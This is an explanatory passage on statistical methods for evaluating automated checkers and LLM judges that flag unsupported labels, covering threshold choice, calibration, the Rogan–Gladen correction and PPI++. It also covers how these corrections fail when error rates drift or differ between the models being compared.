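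### Choosing a threshold

Choosing and evaluating a threshold on the same labels will make it look better than it is. In Valjakka and colleagues' test of BERTScore, kappa for one LLM fell from 0.387 to 0.318 when they chose the threshold on other answers instead of the ones they were scoring.

Faujdar and Kadvani used separate data to choose the thresholds that maximized the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This index gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. If 5% of 1,000 labels are unsupported, a point of detection is 0.5 labels and a point of false alarms is 9.5 labels, so the rule implicitly gives a missed error 19 times the weight of a false alarm. That may be right for a safety report, but a team with little time for review should set its own limit on the number of flags.

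Choosing a threshold doesn't turn the scores into accurate probabilities. A threshold works if unsupported labels tend to score lower than supported ones, even if labels with an entailment score of 0.95 are supported only 70% of the time. The NLI method tested in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) gave 74% of answers a score between 0.9 and 1.0. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and actual frequencies, was 0.368.

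To turn the scores into probabilities, one can group the human-checked labels by score and find the share that are supported in each group. A smooth curve through these shares then gives a probability for any new score. If the curve always rises, the order of the labels stays the same, so this calibration doesn't make the checker better at separating supported labels from unsupported ones.

The conversion also depends on how common unsupported labels are. Suppose half the labels in the checked sample are unsupported, and so are half of those with a particular score. If only 5% of the archive's labels are unsupported and the checker otherwise behaves the same way, a label with that score has a 5% chance of being unsupported. The sample therefore has to match the archive or be weighted to match it.

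### Estimating how many labels are unsupported

The share of labels that a checker flags is usually a poor estimate of the share that are unsupported. Some flags are correct and some are false alarms:

flag rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides leaves the true rate multiplied by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. Dividing by that difference gives

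true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results from LLM judges.

The decision models in GauntletScore achieved a detection rate of roughly 67% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 11%. If a checker with these rates is run on 1,000 labels, 5% of which are unsupported, it flags about 34 of the 50 unsupported labels and 105 of the 950 supported ones. Only about 24% of its flags are correct, and its overall flag rate of 13.8% is almost three times the true rate of unsupported labels. Correcting the flag rate for the detection and false-alarm rates recovers the true rate: (0.138 − 0.11) / (0.67 − 0.11) = 0.05.

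With these error rates, the flag rate equals the true share of unsupported labels only when that share is 25%. The flag rate is too high when the true share is lower and too low when it is higher.

The correction removes the bias, but the result can be very imprecise. This table compares three ways to use 300 human judgements in the example, assuming an archive large enough to make the flag rate exact:

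| Use of 300 human judgements | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Count the unsupported labels in a random sample | 5% | ±2.5 points |
| Check 100 flagged and 200 accepted labels, then weight them | 5% | ±2.0 points |
| Measure the error rates on a random sample, then apply the formula | 5% | ±6.5 points |

The formula does worst because a small error in the false-alarm rate affects 95% of the labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the formula would beat simply counting. Their condition implies that a checker equally accurate on supported and unsupported labels must be at least 85% accurate in the most favourable case, where half the labels are unsupported, and about 96% accurate if only 5% are unsupported. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

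The formula is more useful when new labels arrive regularly and nobody can check a fresh sample each time. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the share of unsupported labels changes, as long as the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. If the flag rate in the example rose from 13.8% to 19.4%, the estimated share of unsupported labels would rise from 5% to 15%.

### When the correction fails

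The most common danger is that the error rates change. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 11% to 14% because technicians began using new abbreviations, the checker would flag 16.7% of the labels. The formula would then give a true rate of about 10%, twice the correct figure. The 67% and 11% are averages over public datasets, so they illustrate the calculation but aren't suitable for correcting results for maintenance records.

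Comparisons between LLMs are especially vulnerable to errors by the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both results with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

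The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. Using separate rates moved the estimated difference between them close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Comparing two labelling models or two prompts therefore requires measuring the checker's error rates separately for each.

That interval is also very wide because the formula divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference called the Youden index, which magnifies any error when the two rates are close. For Gemma's biology answers, the judge's Youden index was only 0.09, so an error of one percentage point is multiplied by about eleven. If the two rates are equal, the flag rate contains no information about the true rate and the formula is undefined.

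Fiedler got more stable results from PPI++, which starts with the error rate people find in a sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. For the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points, so even this method couldn't fully make up for such a weak judge.

A flag rate below the false-alarm rate is another warning. If the checker in the example flagged 9% of the labels, the formula would give an estimated true rate of −3.6%. The likely cause is either chance or a false-alarm rate that doesn't apply to these labels, and reporting the result as zero would hide this.

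A low flag rate is not reassuring if the checker misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in transaction agents. If a judge caught 20% of errors and raised no false alarms, a flag rate of 1% would mean a true error rate of 5%. According to the paper, a flag rate of zero from such a judge sets no useful limit on the true rate without independent human checks.

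The study's detection rate also applied to patterns of failure, while its flags applied to single conversation turns, so its corrected figures are only illustrations. The same mismatch can occur with labels. A detection rate measured on single claims can't correct the share of whole descriptions that were flagged, because a description with three claims has three chances to fail.
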